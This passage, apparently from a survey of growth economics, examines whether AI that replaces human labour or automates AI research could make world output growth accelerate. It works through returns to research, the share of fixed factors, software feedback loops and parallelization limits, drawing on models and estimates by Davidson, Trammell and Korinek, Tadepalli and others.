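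Davidson used several growth models to ask what would have happened if only one of the two things had changed. He found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output, even with returns to research as poor as those observed. He also found that the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if returns had been much better.

Roodman's four-input economy supports the first finding but only partly supports the second. For growth to accelerate in this economy, the left side of its instability condition has to exceed 1. The table gives the value of that left side, with a small allowance for the effect of technology on education.

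| Value of φ | Population responds to output | Population does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, Roodman's illustrative value | 1.57: accelerates | 1.29: accelerates |
| −3.0, from US data | 1.15: accelerates | 0.86: does not accelerate |

With φ at −3.0, whether growth accelerates depends on how population responds to output, as Davidson says. With φ at −0.5, growth would have kept accelerating even if population had stopped responding to output, because machines, education and research budgets would have been enough. That result requires education to rise with output forever. If people's skills also stop responding to output, the total falls to 0.97 and acceleration ends.

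Davidson's second finding is stronger in models where research depends on the number of people instead of the amount of spending. In these models, a constant number of researchers produces slowing growth for any φ below 1, even when the difficulty of finding new ideas is mild.

The demographic transition is therefore the better explanation, since poor returns alone would not have stopped the acceleration at any value of φ close to the estimates. But poor returns probably explain why other inputs could not take over when population stopped responding. This argument is based on what would have happened in models, so it depends on the models being roughly right. Davidson considers it reasonable to remain uncertain about the cause.

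### What would happen if labour responded to output again?

The argument about AI depends on why growth stopped accelerating, and the explanations differ. If the demographic transition ended the acceleration, making labour accumulable again should restart it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that, with r at 0.32, growth accelerates if the exponents of all the other accumulable inputs add up to more than 0.68. They would add up to 1 if people could copy everything except ideas, and to 0.9 if natural resources had the exponent that Roodman gives them.

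But the acceleration could be slow. With Roodman's exponents and φ at −3.0, the scale effect is only 0.13, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about a tenth. Starting from 3% a year, growth would take about 230 years to reach 30%. With Erdil and Besiroglu's r and no fixed factor, the scale effect is 0.24 and it would take about 125 years. Growth could reach 30% much sooner only if it jumped at the start, for instance because people can build the new labour much faster than they can raise children.

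If a fall in returns to research ended the acceleration, accumulable labour should still restart it, because both modern estimates of r are well above the 0.1 that Roodman's economy requires. Another steep fall in returns could prevent that. If returns recovered, growth could accelerate even without a new form of labour, a possibility Davidson also mentions.

Galor and Weil's model suggests a stronger effect. In their model, parents' decisions stop growth from accelerating, and this limit would not apply to labour that people manufacture. If technology after the transition also follows Romer's rule, with φ equal to 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of technology. Peretto's model suggests a weaker effect, because new firms might absorb the additional research effort as they absorbed earlier increases.

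More labour would also matter less if institutional changes caused most of the past acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as a reason to be less confident that a larger workforce would be enough to accelerate growth, although they still find the argument for acceleration persuasive. In Jones's simulation, better rewards for inventors raised the output of ideas more than twice as much as the larger population did. Adding billions of workers without a similar improvement in how the economy used them would repeat only the smaller of these two changes.

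## Would AI that replaces human labour restart the acceleration?

Davidson argues that it would, because people can use output to build machines but not human workers. In his thought experiment, Google announces robots that can do any task a human worker can do, at a lower cost. Total labour then equals human plus robot labour. Robots are a form of capital, so society can invest output in building more of them. Higher output therefore leads to more labour again, as it did before the demographic transition. More ideas raise output, more output pays for more robots, and the extra robots find more ideas.

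The argument also works if one thinks of AI as capital. Today, extra capital has diminishing returns because people have to operate it. Davidson imagines handing out laptops until nobody is left to use another one. AI that replaced both the laptop and its user would remove that limit.

AI could restart the acceleration without being a perfect substitute for workers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough machines can make up for any shortage of workers, but if it is below 1, a fixed number of workers limits output, however many machines they have. Trammell and Korinek put the current elasticity between machines and workers at no more than 1.

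A one-line model is enough to follow what happens once machines can do everything:

Y = A × K^(1−γ)

K stands for everything people can build, including the robots and computers that do the work. The exponent γ is the combined share of fixed factors such as land. The equation omits human labour because machines soon vastly outnumber people. The result depends on how technology, A, changes.

### If technology stands still

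Suppose first that there are no fixed factors, so γ is zero and output is A × K, as in the earlier economy with capital alone. The growth rate is then constant, at s × A minus the fraction of machines that wears out each year, where s is the saving rate. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If each machine builds half a machine a year, society saves 40% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows 15% a year. Human workers' share of income falls towards zero.

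Growth in this economy is steady but could still be explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap the machines would have to be for that. They combine digital workers with ordinary capital, giving the workers an exponent of 0.7, and hold technology at its present US level. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the computing and electricity for one worker's worth of AI cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They put the actual cost at about $15,000, using 2024 hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is just enough for 30% growth.

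The estimate is sensitive to the cost of the machines, because growth in this model is proportional to that cost raised to the power −0.7. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, at the higher end of estimates, growth falls from 30% to about 6%. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies. Adding $100,000 per worker for these, roughly the price of an industrial welding robot, lowers growth from 30% to about 7%. On the other hand, the price of computation has been halving about every two and a half years, and Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI may come to need less computation than a brain for the same work.

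Full automation doesn't imply explosive growth unless the machines are also cheap, and they would be profitable long before they were cheap enough. Trammell and Korinek show that as an economy accumulates capital, wages rise until it pays to build robots, even if robots never get cheaper. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the US, about $424,000 of capital per worker, a robot worker would be worth building at any cost below roughly $1 million. But at $1 million each, robots would multiply so slowly that the resulting growth would be under 2% a year.

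In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast an economy could expand if it used the production methods of 2017, needed no human workers and reinvested all it could. The calculation uses US government tables for that year, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Physical output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumption. Growth would be slower at first, because few of the robots and automated factories exist. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

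Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow this economy, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is sensitive to that cost. The results differ because in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, digital workers always absorb 70% of investment, however cheap they become, as the economy keeps using more of them in place of other capital. In Binder's tables, each industry needs inputs in fixed proportions, so cheap robots are a small part of the total and growth depends on how fast factories and power stations can be built. Binder's figures are better grounded in how production works, but they count physical goods, and he doesn't try to convert them into GWP because the prices of those goods would collapse.

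When the human population doubles, output can double by supplying the same goods to twice as many people. Extra machines don't consume, so the additional output has to go to the same people, as more or better goods, or into further machines. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI could not also speed up research. But they argue that output could still grow by orders of magnitude without any new technology if everyone in a country reached the living standards of its richest residents.

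If γ is above zero, machines have diminishing returns and growth eventually slows. Suppose growth, before subtracting wear and tear, starts at 30%. By the time the number of machines has grown a thousandfold, it has fallen to 21% if γ is 0.05, or to 3% if γ is 1/3.

### If technology improves at a fixed rate

Without fixed factors, steady improvement in technology makes growth accelerate, though output stays finite at every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a Type I growth explosion. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

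Trammell and Korinek also address the complaint that nobody in these models changes their behaviour, by asking whether people would stop saving as they became rich. They find that saving could not fall fast enough to end the acceleration unless people's willingness to postpone consumption for a return gradually shrank to nothing as they got richer.

Even a small fixed factor changes the long-run pattern, though. Suppose that output and machines both grow at a rate g, and technology at a rate g_A. The production function then requires g = g_A + (1−γ) × g, which gives

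g = g_A / γ

With fixed factors in the model, growth settles at a constant rate instead of rising forever. If technology improves by 1% a year, that rate is 3% when the fixed factors' share, γ, is one third, 10% when it is a tenth and 20% when it is a twentieth. Today human labour is in effect a fixed factor too, with a share of about two thirds, so the same formula gives only 1.5%. Trammell and Korinek regard the loss of acceleration as a technicality if γ is small, since full automation would still multiply growth more than tenfold.

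The pace of technology matters as much as γ. In a 2001 model by Hanson, which Davidson describes, computers do the automated work and their productivity doubles every two years. Full automation then raises growth from 4.3% a year to 45%. Without any feedback through research, explosive growth thus depends on whether the machines that replace workers improve as fast as computers or only as fast as the economy as a whole.

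### If research is paid for out of output

Now let a fixed share of output pay for machines that do research. As before, technology grows at a rate proportional to

R^λ / A^(1−φ)

where R is research effort, now proportional to output. The condition for an explosion comes from following a small improvement in technology around the loop.

Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises, people build more machines, and output rises further, until machines have caught up with output. By the formula in the last section, output is then higher by 1/γ per cent. Research effort rises by the same percentage, which on its own raises technology's growth rate by λ/γ per cent. Meanwhile ideas have become harder to find, which lowers that growth rate by 1−φ per cent. Technology accelerates if the gain is larger than the loss, so if λ/γ exceeds 1−φ. Rearranged, this is

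r > γ

with r = λ/(1−φ), the returns to research. It is Kremer's condition for accelerating population growth with machines in the place of people, as Trammell and Korinek also observe.

If φ = −3, the low value from US research data, and λ = 1, growth accelerates only when fixed factors have a share below 25%. Each 1% improvement in technology makes further ideas 4% harder to find, so research must rise by 4% to keep growth steady. If the fixed share is 10%, the same improvement eventually raises output and research by 10%, and growth accelerates. If the share is 25%, they rise by 4% and growth is steady. If it is one third, they rise by only 3% and growth slows.

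A φ of −3 is a cautious choice here because it partly reflects researchers' rising wages. Spending on machines would not buy less over time unless the machines also became more expensive. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of −2.1, the limit on fixed factors rises to 32%.

The derivation assumes that machines have time to catch up with output, which is not quite true when growth is accelerating. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a proof that avoids this assumption. Aghion, Jones and Jones stated the condition in 2019, but Trammell found an error in their proof and supplied a correct one. Jones suspected there was a simpler argument, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found it in December 2025. This proof replaces K and A with K^γ and A^(1−φ), in the notation used here, so that neither variable slows its own growth. Each still speeds up the other's growth, and a standard test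 shows under what conditions they become infinite at a finite date.

Jones's condition is more general because it allows for partial automation:

[σ/(1−α)] × [β/(1−φ)] > 1

In this formula σ measures how strongly technology raises output, α is capital's exponent in producing goods and β is its exponent in research. With σ = 1, 1−α = γ and β = λ, the condition becomes r/γ > 1, as before. The left side is the loop gain, the size of each round of feedback relative to the previous one. If r is 0.25 and γ is 10%, the loop gain is 2.5. A 1% improvement in technology leads to 10% more capital, which leads to a further 2.5% improvement in technology. If γ were 50% instead, each round would be half the size of the one before. Wear and tear doesn't affect the condition because it becomes negligible near a singularity.

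### How fast would the acceleration be?

The shortcut gives the right condition for acceleration but gets the speed wrong because it ignores the time it takes to build machines. Roodman's exact solution for such economies gives a scale effect of B = (r−γ)/(1+r−γ) when λ is 1. The table shows B for different shares of fixed factors, and how long growth would take to rise from 10% to 30% a year if the one-variable law held throughout.

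| Share of fixed factors (γ) | B if φ = −3.0 | Years from 10% to 30% | B if φ = −2.1 | Years from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 33 | 0.24 | 27 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 40 | 0.21 | 31 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 51 | 0.18 | 37 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 140 | 0.11 | 61 |
| 25% | 0 | Never | 0.07 | 98 |
| 33% | −0.09 | Never | −0.01 | Never |

The starting rate matters more than any other number here. With fixed factors at 10% and φ at −3, growth takes 13 years to reach 30% if it starts at 20%, 51 years if it starts at 10%, and, as calculated earlier, 230 years if it starts at 3%. The feedback through research determines whether growth keeps accelerating, but it adds little to a forecast of explosive growth this century unless cheap machines have already raised growth well above its present rate. That forecast depends more on the cost of the machines and how fast they can build more of themselves than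 on the singularity.

### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek's review, revised in 2025 and published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, compares cases in which AI automates only part of the economy. Its most robust finding is that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, for the reasons just given.

Automating research alone has a weaker effect in Trammell and Korinek's standard case. People are still necessary for production, so a 1% improvement in technology raises output, and with it the machines available for research, by only about 1%. But ideas also become about 3% harder to find, on Bloom and colleagues' estimate, so growth does not explode. Long-run growth in technology rises from a third of the population growth rate to a half, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if population grows by 1%. Growth could be much faster for a while as more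 machines were used for research, and the more lasting effect might be to bring forward the automation of production. Trammell and Korinek also discuss why automated research might have better returns than human research, in which case automating research could be enough to cause an explosion.

If AI automates both, they find that output becomes infinite at a finite date under almost any parameters of the semi-endogenous model. Some other theories of research limit how fast technology can advance. Experiments may have to follow one another in sequence, so that adding researchers beyond some point makes no difference, or faster progress may make each invention obsolete so quickly that firms stop paying for inventions. In either case, full automation would lead to the economy described earlier, in which growth is much faster but there is no singularity.

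Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for a similar view. They consider increasing returns the strongest argument for explosive growth, because it holds even if returns to research diminish steeply. The second, that a digital workforce could grow rapidly, does not depend on any new technology. They give less weight to the third, that automating most tasks within a decade or so could cause a large one-off jump in output even if people still did the rest. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn that this means applying the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

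Davidson's estimate assumes that the robots exist. He gives an 80% chance that they would tend to cause explosive growth and a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, which leaves about a 60% chance of explosive growth. He based the 80% on his study of growth models, but says he did very little research on the 25%.

### Does the result follow from a knife-edge assumption?

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), calls these forecasts "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". Once AI can do all human work, labour disappears from the production function and output depends only on inputs that people can accumulate. In the simplest such model, capital's exponent is exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually end growth, and if it is slightly higher, output grows ever faster,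 without limit. Hammond concludes that Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, built explosive growth into their models by assumption.

This is correct for the economy without new technology, where growth is steady only if γ is exactly zero, and for the one where technology improves at a fixed rate, since any fixed factor stops the acceleration. But it is wrong for the economy that pays for research out of output, which is the one that produces the singularity. As the table shows, growth in that economy accelerates for any fixed share between zero and 25% when φ is −3. If the share is 5%, growth accelerates for any φ above −19. A small change in either number makes the acceleration slightly faster or slower. Only steady growth requires an exact value, because it occurs only when r equals γ.

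Hammond's word "trivial" is easier to defend. If labour really drops out of production and fixed factors are small, explosive growth follows from a few lines of algebra, so the models add little evidence beyond those two assumptions. The rest of his case can be read as an attack on the assumptions and on the value of r.

He doubts, for instance, that returns to research (r) would stay at 0.32 if AI multiplied the number of researchers, and expects them to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. A constant r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so he is claiming that the difficulty will rise more steeply than it has in the past. He may be right, as nobody has observed research on such a scale. How much this matters depends on γ, the share of fixed factors. To stop the acceleration, r would have to fall by more than 80% if γ is 5%, but only by about 40% if γ is 20%.

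He also objects that increasing returns in one industry need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria might reinvest its revenue in better ways of making pizza, but people may eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and many of the ideas are useless for making those. This resembles Peretto's model, in which new firms absorb the benefits of a larger research effort. If that model describes the economy well, more research would not speed up technological progress. Growth in a fully automated economy would then be g_A/γ, which rules out a singularity but not explosive growth.

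Hammond also points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers keeps the value of one more worker very low. Trammell and Korinek also reason from immigration, but conclude that wages recover once the economy has built enough capital for the larger workforce, provided that robots have the same skills as people and there are no fixed factors. If land or resources are scarce, wages can fall and stay low. Hammond's argument from Qatar therefore also depends on γ, or on how quickly the rest of the capital can be built.

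Hammond himself forecasts a dramatic but temporary rise in growth, and struggles to imagine it ever reaching a sustained 30%. He relies on the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that technology improves by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, with only one break in 130 years of US data, around 1930. On this pattern, technology that improves by 1% this year would double in a century and then improve by 0.5% a year. Growth would fade, as Hammond says, but if machines did all the work and the fixed factors' share were 5%, it would fade from about 20% a year to 10% over that century. For growth to stay moderate throughout, the fixed factors' share must be much larger, or human labour must remain necessary.

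### How large are the fixed factors?

According to Trammell and Korinek, less than 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and that share is not clearly rising. Kremer used a share of one third for farming societies, a high estimate based on what sharecroppers paid for land. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Binder adds that mining accounts for only about 1% of US output, so even large increases in its costs would do little to slow an automated economy.

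Today's shares are a good guide only if they stay the same as the economy grows, as they do in the Cobb-Douglas form. If machines are a poor substitute for some resource, it becomes more expensive as machines multiply, and its share of income rises. For example, a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer technical account of Binder's estimate, commented that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. People would use less of both, but gold is important in electronics.

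Trammell and Korinek analyse a version in which resources become a hard limit. In the long run, output can then grow only as fast as people learn to use resources more efficiently. If ideas get harder to find at the rate estimated today, growth eventually slows even with everything automated. But the slowdown begins only after the share of resources passes the critical level. With φ at −3, that share would have to rise from under 5% to 25%, and the economy would accelerate in the meantime.

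### Does labour really drop out?

Human labour has a much larger share of income than land or minerals, so any part of it that machines cannot replace matters more. If resources have a 5% share and φ is −3, the work that machines cannot do would have to keep less than 20% of income for growth to accelerate. In a similar calculation that also includes human researchers and sets φ at −2, Davidson finds that capital's share would have to exceed 75% in both production and research. It is now about 40% and has risen by only about 5% in 20 years, so at that rate reaching 75% would take more than a century. Trammell and Korinek likewise find no sign in data up to 2025 that machines have become easy substitutes for workers in general.

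The trend would be a poor guide if AI became able to do everything people can. Trammell and Korinek argue that humans have a finite set of abilities, so machines with all of them could also do any new job the economy created. Binder argues that AI would take over physical work soon after office work, because a system that had mastered every remote job, including engineering and animation, would know enough to control a robot. He wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to that point.

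Hammond replies that people would still pay for human work that machines can already do. Fully automatic coffee machines exist, yet baristas in Washington earn several times the average Indian wage, because customers there are rich enough to want a person to pour their coffee. Trammell and Korinek's analysis suggests that the effect depends on where in the economy such work remains. The whole economy slows if building machines requires people, but if only consumer services require them, the stock of machines can keep growing while consumption lags behind. If the production of consumer goods has exponents of one third for machines and two thirds for people, a stock of machines that grew by 30% a year would raise consumption by about 10% a year.

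## Is it enough to automate AI research?

The results so far assume that AI can do most kinds of work, including physical work. Several recent papers examine a much narrower form of automation, in which AI takes over only the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. In the modern version of this argument, described by Chan (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI systems.

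Good's conclusion does not necessarily follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates only if better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. The growth models have the same condition, with output in place of the quality of AI.

### The software loop

Let A now stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a given set of chips. Under the semi-endogenous research rule, the growth rate of A is proportional to

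R^λ / A^(1−φ)

where R is research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research on its own software and that the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as good then does the work of twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to A, and

growth rate of A = constant × A^B, where B = λ − (1−φ)

This is the one-variable law again. Since r, the returns to software research, equals λ/(1−φ), the scale effect B equals λ × (1 − 1/r), which is above zero only if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, doubling all the research done so far doubles the quality of the software, which is just enough to supply the next doubling of research. Progress accelerates towards a singularity if r is higher, and slows down if r is lower, even though no human is holding it back.

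For growth to accelerate in a fully automated economy, r only has to exceed γ, the share of fixed factors, because better technology also raises output, which can be invested in more machines. In the software loop nobody builds more machines, so γ is in effect 1 and r has to exceed 1. Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and at that value software progress would slow down. It can accelerate on its own only if research on AI software has much higher returns than research in general.

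### Are the returns above one?

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both have roughly tripled every year, which puts r at about 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the work a chip can do on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07.

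Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models and computer vision. The table also shows what each central estimate would mean for the loop if λ is 1 and software is improving threefold a year when AI takes over the research.

| Basis of the estimate | r (range) | Change in software's growth rate with each doubling of quality | Years until the equation gives infinity |
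|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | −13% | Never |
| Language models, Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | +5% | 14 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | +15% | 4.4 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | +39% | 1.9 |

The times are short because software starts from such a high growth rate. With a B of 0.07, software reaches infinity in 14 years, while world output growing at 3% a year would need centuries. But the years in the last column are sensitive to the assumptions. They double if λ is a half, and they shrink if the first automated workforce does far more research than the people it replaces.

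Three of the four ranges include 1, so the evidence does not settle whether software alone would accelerate. Most of the doubt comes from the growth rate of software. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Tadepalli's preferred measure is the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, inferred from the prices of models that anyone can download. This measure covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on the cost of training. The plausible range for software growth is 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year.

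With a fixed number of chips, researchers might also make slower progress than they have in the past. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have cut training costs by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only at a larger scale, some of the measured software progress depended on companies buying more chips each year.

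Researchers also need chips for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computation in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. Suppose research effort is a Cobb-Douglas combination of AI labour, with an exponent of x, and a fixed stock of chips for experiments. Doubling AI labour then multiplies research effort by only 2^x, and the condition becomes r × x > 1. Researchers' pay has been about a third of the cost of training a model. If x were also a third, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than every central estimate in the table.

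That calculation is probably too pessimistic, since better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips have been inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so its results concern only whether AI can replace human researchers' thinking.

### When AI can do only part of the research

The standard model of the software loop treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which is hard to believe. A million copies of a mediocre AI system might likewise fail at something one excellent researcher could do.

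Tadepalli therefore distinguishes efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. A self-sustaining explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

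Nobody has a list of every task in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. Less than half of the growth in time horizons comes from better software, and the rest comes from growth in computation, which would stop if the number of chips were fixed. Without the growth from computation, the returns for capability are still 3.45, far above the required 1. The condition on efficiency is the same as the software loop's, r > 1, and is barely met, with r at 1.07.

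When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. The 49% depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so Tadepalli says it should not be read as the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short is more robust, though it assumes that time horizons are a good measure of what AI can do in research.

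Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling individual tasks and ask how strong the feedback is now. Their condition is a loop gain, the product of three elasticities:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

The first is about 1, and the third is about 6.5 if one measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

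The actual gain per point seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for skilled programmers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If their estimate is right, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required around a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the earliest language models didn't help researchers.

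A gain of 9% per point corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.6. Progress would then slow if companies stopped adding researchers and chips, but the feedback would still speed it up considerably while they kept adding them. Each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. If the loop gain stayed at 0.6, algorithms would eventually improve about two and a half times as fast as they would without help from AI. Forecasters have been more cautious about speed-ups of this size. In a 2025 survey described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two, and generalist forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

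Faster progress in AI research might also fail to speed up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. The software loop can accelerate even if only the narrow ones improve. That acceleration could be brief if AI is good at improving some parts of the software and poor at others, because the gains in the parts it is good at can run out. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast.

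### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

The amount of work AI can do, or AI labour, depends on software, the quality of chips and the number of chips people buy. Davidson and colleagues include all three in a network of sectors, some doing research and others producing goods. Two kinds of feedback connect the sectors. In the technological loop, AI improves software and chips, which provide more AI labour for further research. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and more research.

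Growth becomes superexponential if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a matrix records how strongly each accumulable input speeds up the others, much as Roodman's does, growth accelerates when its largest eigenvalue is above 1. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says more simply that, for this to happen, every dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

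In the model, growth becomes superexponential once AI takes over just 13% of human tasks in each sector.

A simplified version of the network gives nearly the same number and shows more clearly why it is so low. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and AI labour rises by 1 per cent. Research effort then rises by f per cent in every field, and each technology improves by f × r per cent, where r is the returns to research in that field. Better chips and software add to AI labour directly, while goods production and other research raise output, which pays for more chips. The table sets r to 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for other technology, and assumes that human labour earns two thirds of income.

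| Where AI does the work | Further increase in AI labour |
|---|---|
| Research on chips | 5 × f |
| Research on software | 1 × f |
| Production of goods | 1 × f |
| Other research | 0.5 × f |
| Total | 7.5 × f |

The loop sustains itself if the total exceeds the original 1%, so f must be above 1/7.5, or 13%. Two thirds of the total comes from chips. The return of 5 on chip research follows from the φ of about 0.8 in the history of Moore's law. If that return were 1, the threshold would be 29%. In Davidson and colleagues' full model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, compared with five times in the simplified version.

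The other crucial assumption is the Cobb-Douglas form, which rules out bottlenecks, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. If the remaining human tasks increasingly held back progress, additional AI labour would contribute less and less, and growth would trail off. In their model, automating new tasks fast enough can offset this, but with bottlenecks the 13% would no longer be enough by itself.

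The threshold also doesn't determine when growth would explode. Just above 13%, the scale effect is close to zero, and Davidson and colleagues note that output could take many decades to become infinite. Growth could already be much faster than today just below the threshold. Long-run growth is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − loop gain), so it has about doubled when the loop gain reaches a half. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double it.

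They also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The simplified network suggests how these two assumptions combine. Full automation of software research contributes a loop gain of 1, which on its own would keep software improving at a constant rate. The other sectors add 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.3, for a total of about 1.3. The time is short because the simulation is calibrated to recent AI progress, in which software improves about threefold a year and total computation doubles every seven months. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks and starts with software research already fully automated.

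GWP growth need not look explosive for most of those six years. If AI does 5% of the work in goods production and labour earns two thirds of income, ten times as much AI labour raises output by about 8%, and a thousand times as much raises it by 26%, before any extra capital accumulates. AI labour would therefore have to multiply more than a thousandfold each year to make GWP grow by more than 30% a year in this way. Output could explode earlier only if AI took over far more of the work outside the laboratories. That could well happen if AI's capabilities improved so quickly, but the simulation holds the share at 5%.

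### Can a million researchers work at once?

All these calculations assume that extra researchers always help. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, but if doubling research effort speeds up progress by 40%, every further doubling speeds it up by another 40%, without limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times.

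Trammell, who is head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, adds a ceiling to the research equation:

effective research effort = the smaller of R and P

R is again the amount of research labour and equipment. P is what Trammell calls parallelization technology, meaning everything that makes it possible to divide research into tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

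The ceiling in AI research has two sources. First, some steps in training and experiments have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each experiment. Second, AI researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. They can't avoid this by trying everything at once, because there are far too many possible models to store, let alone test.

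One can add the ceiling to the software loop by supposing that P rises by p per cent for each 1% improvement in software. If p is at least 1, the ceiling rises as fast as the automated workforce, and the earlier results stand. If p is lower, the ceiling eventually binds, and the scale effect falls from λ × (1 − 1/r) to

B = λ × (p − 1/r)

With an r of 1.89, the highest estimate in the earlier table, software progress still accelerates if p is above 0.53. At 0.53, automation can raise the rate of progress, but progress does not then accelerate. At 0.7, progress accelerates, but the equation takes 5.3 years to reach infinity instead of 1.9 if the ceiling binds from the start. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07, p would have to be above 0.93 for progress to accelerate. These possibilities correspond to Trammell's three cases, in which the ceiling leaves the explosion unchanged, delays it or prevents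 it.

The value of p cannot be estimated from past data on r. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually limited progress, so the ceiling has rarely mattered. It would matter only once the number of researchers grew much faster than it ever has. The existing estimates of r are still useful, because if r is below 1, software does not explode whatever the value of p. But an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict that an explosion will happen, or when.

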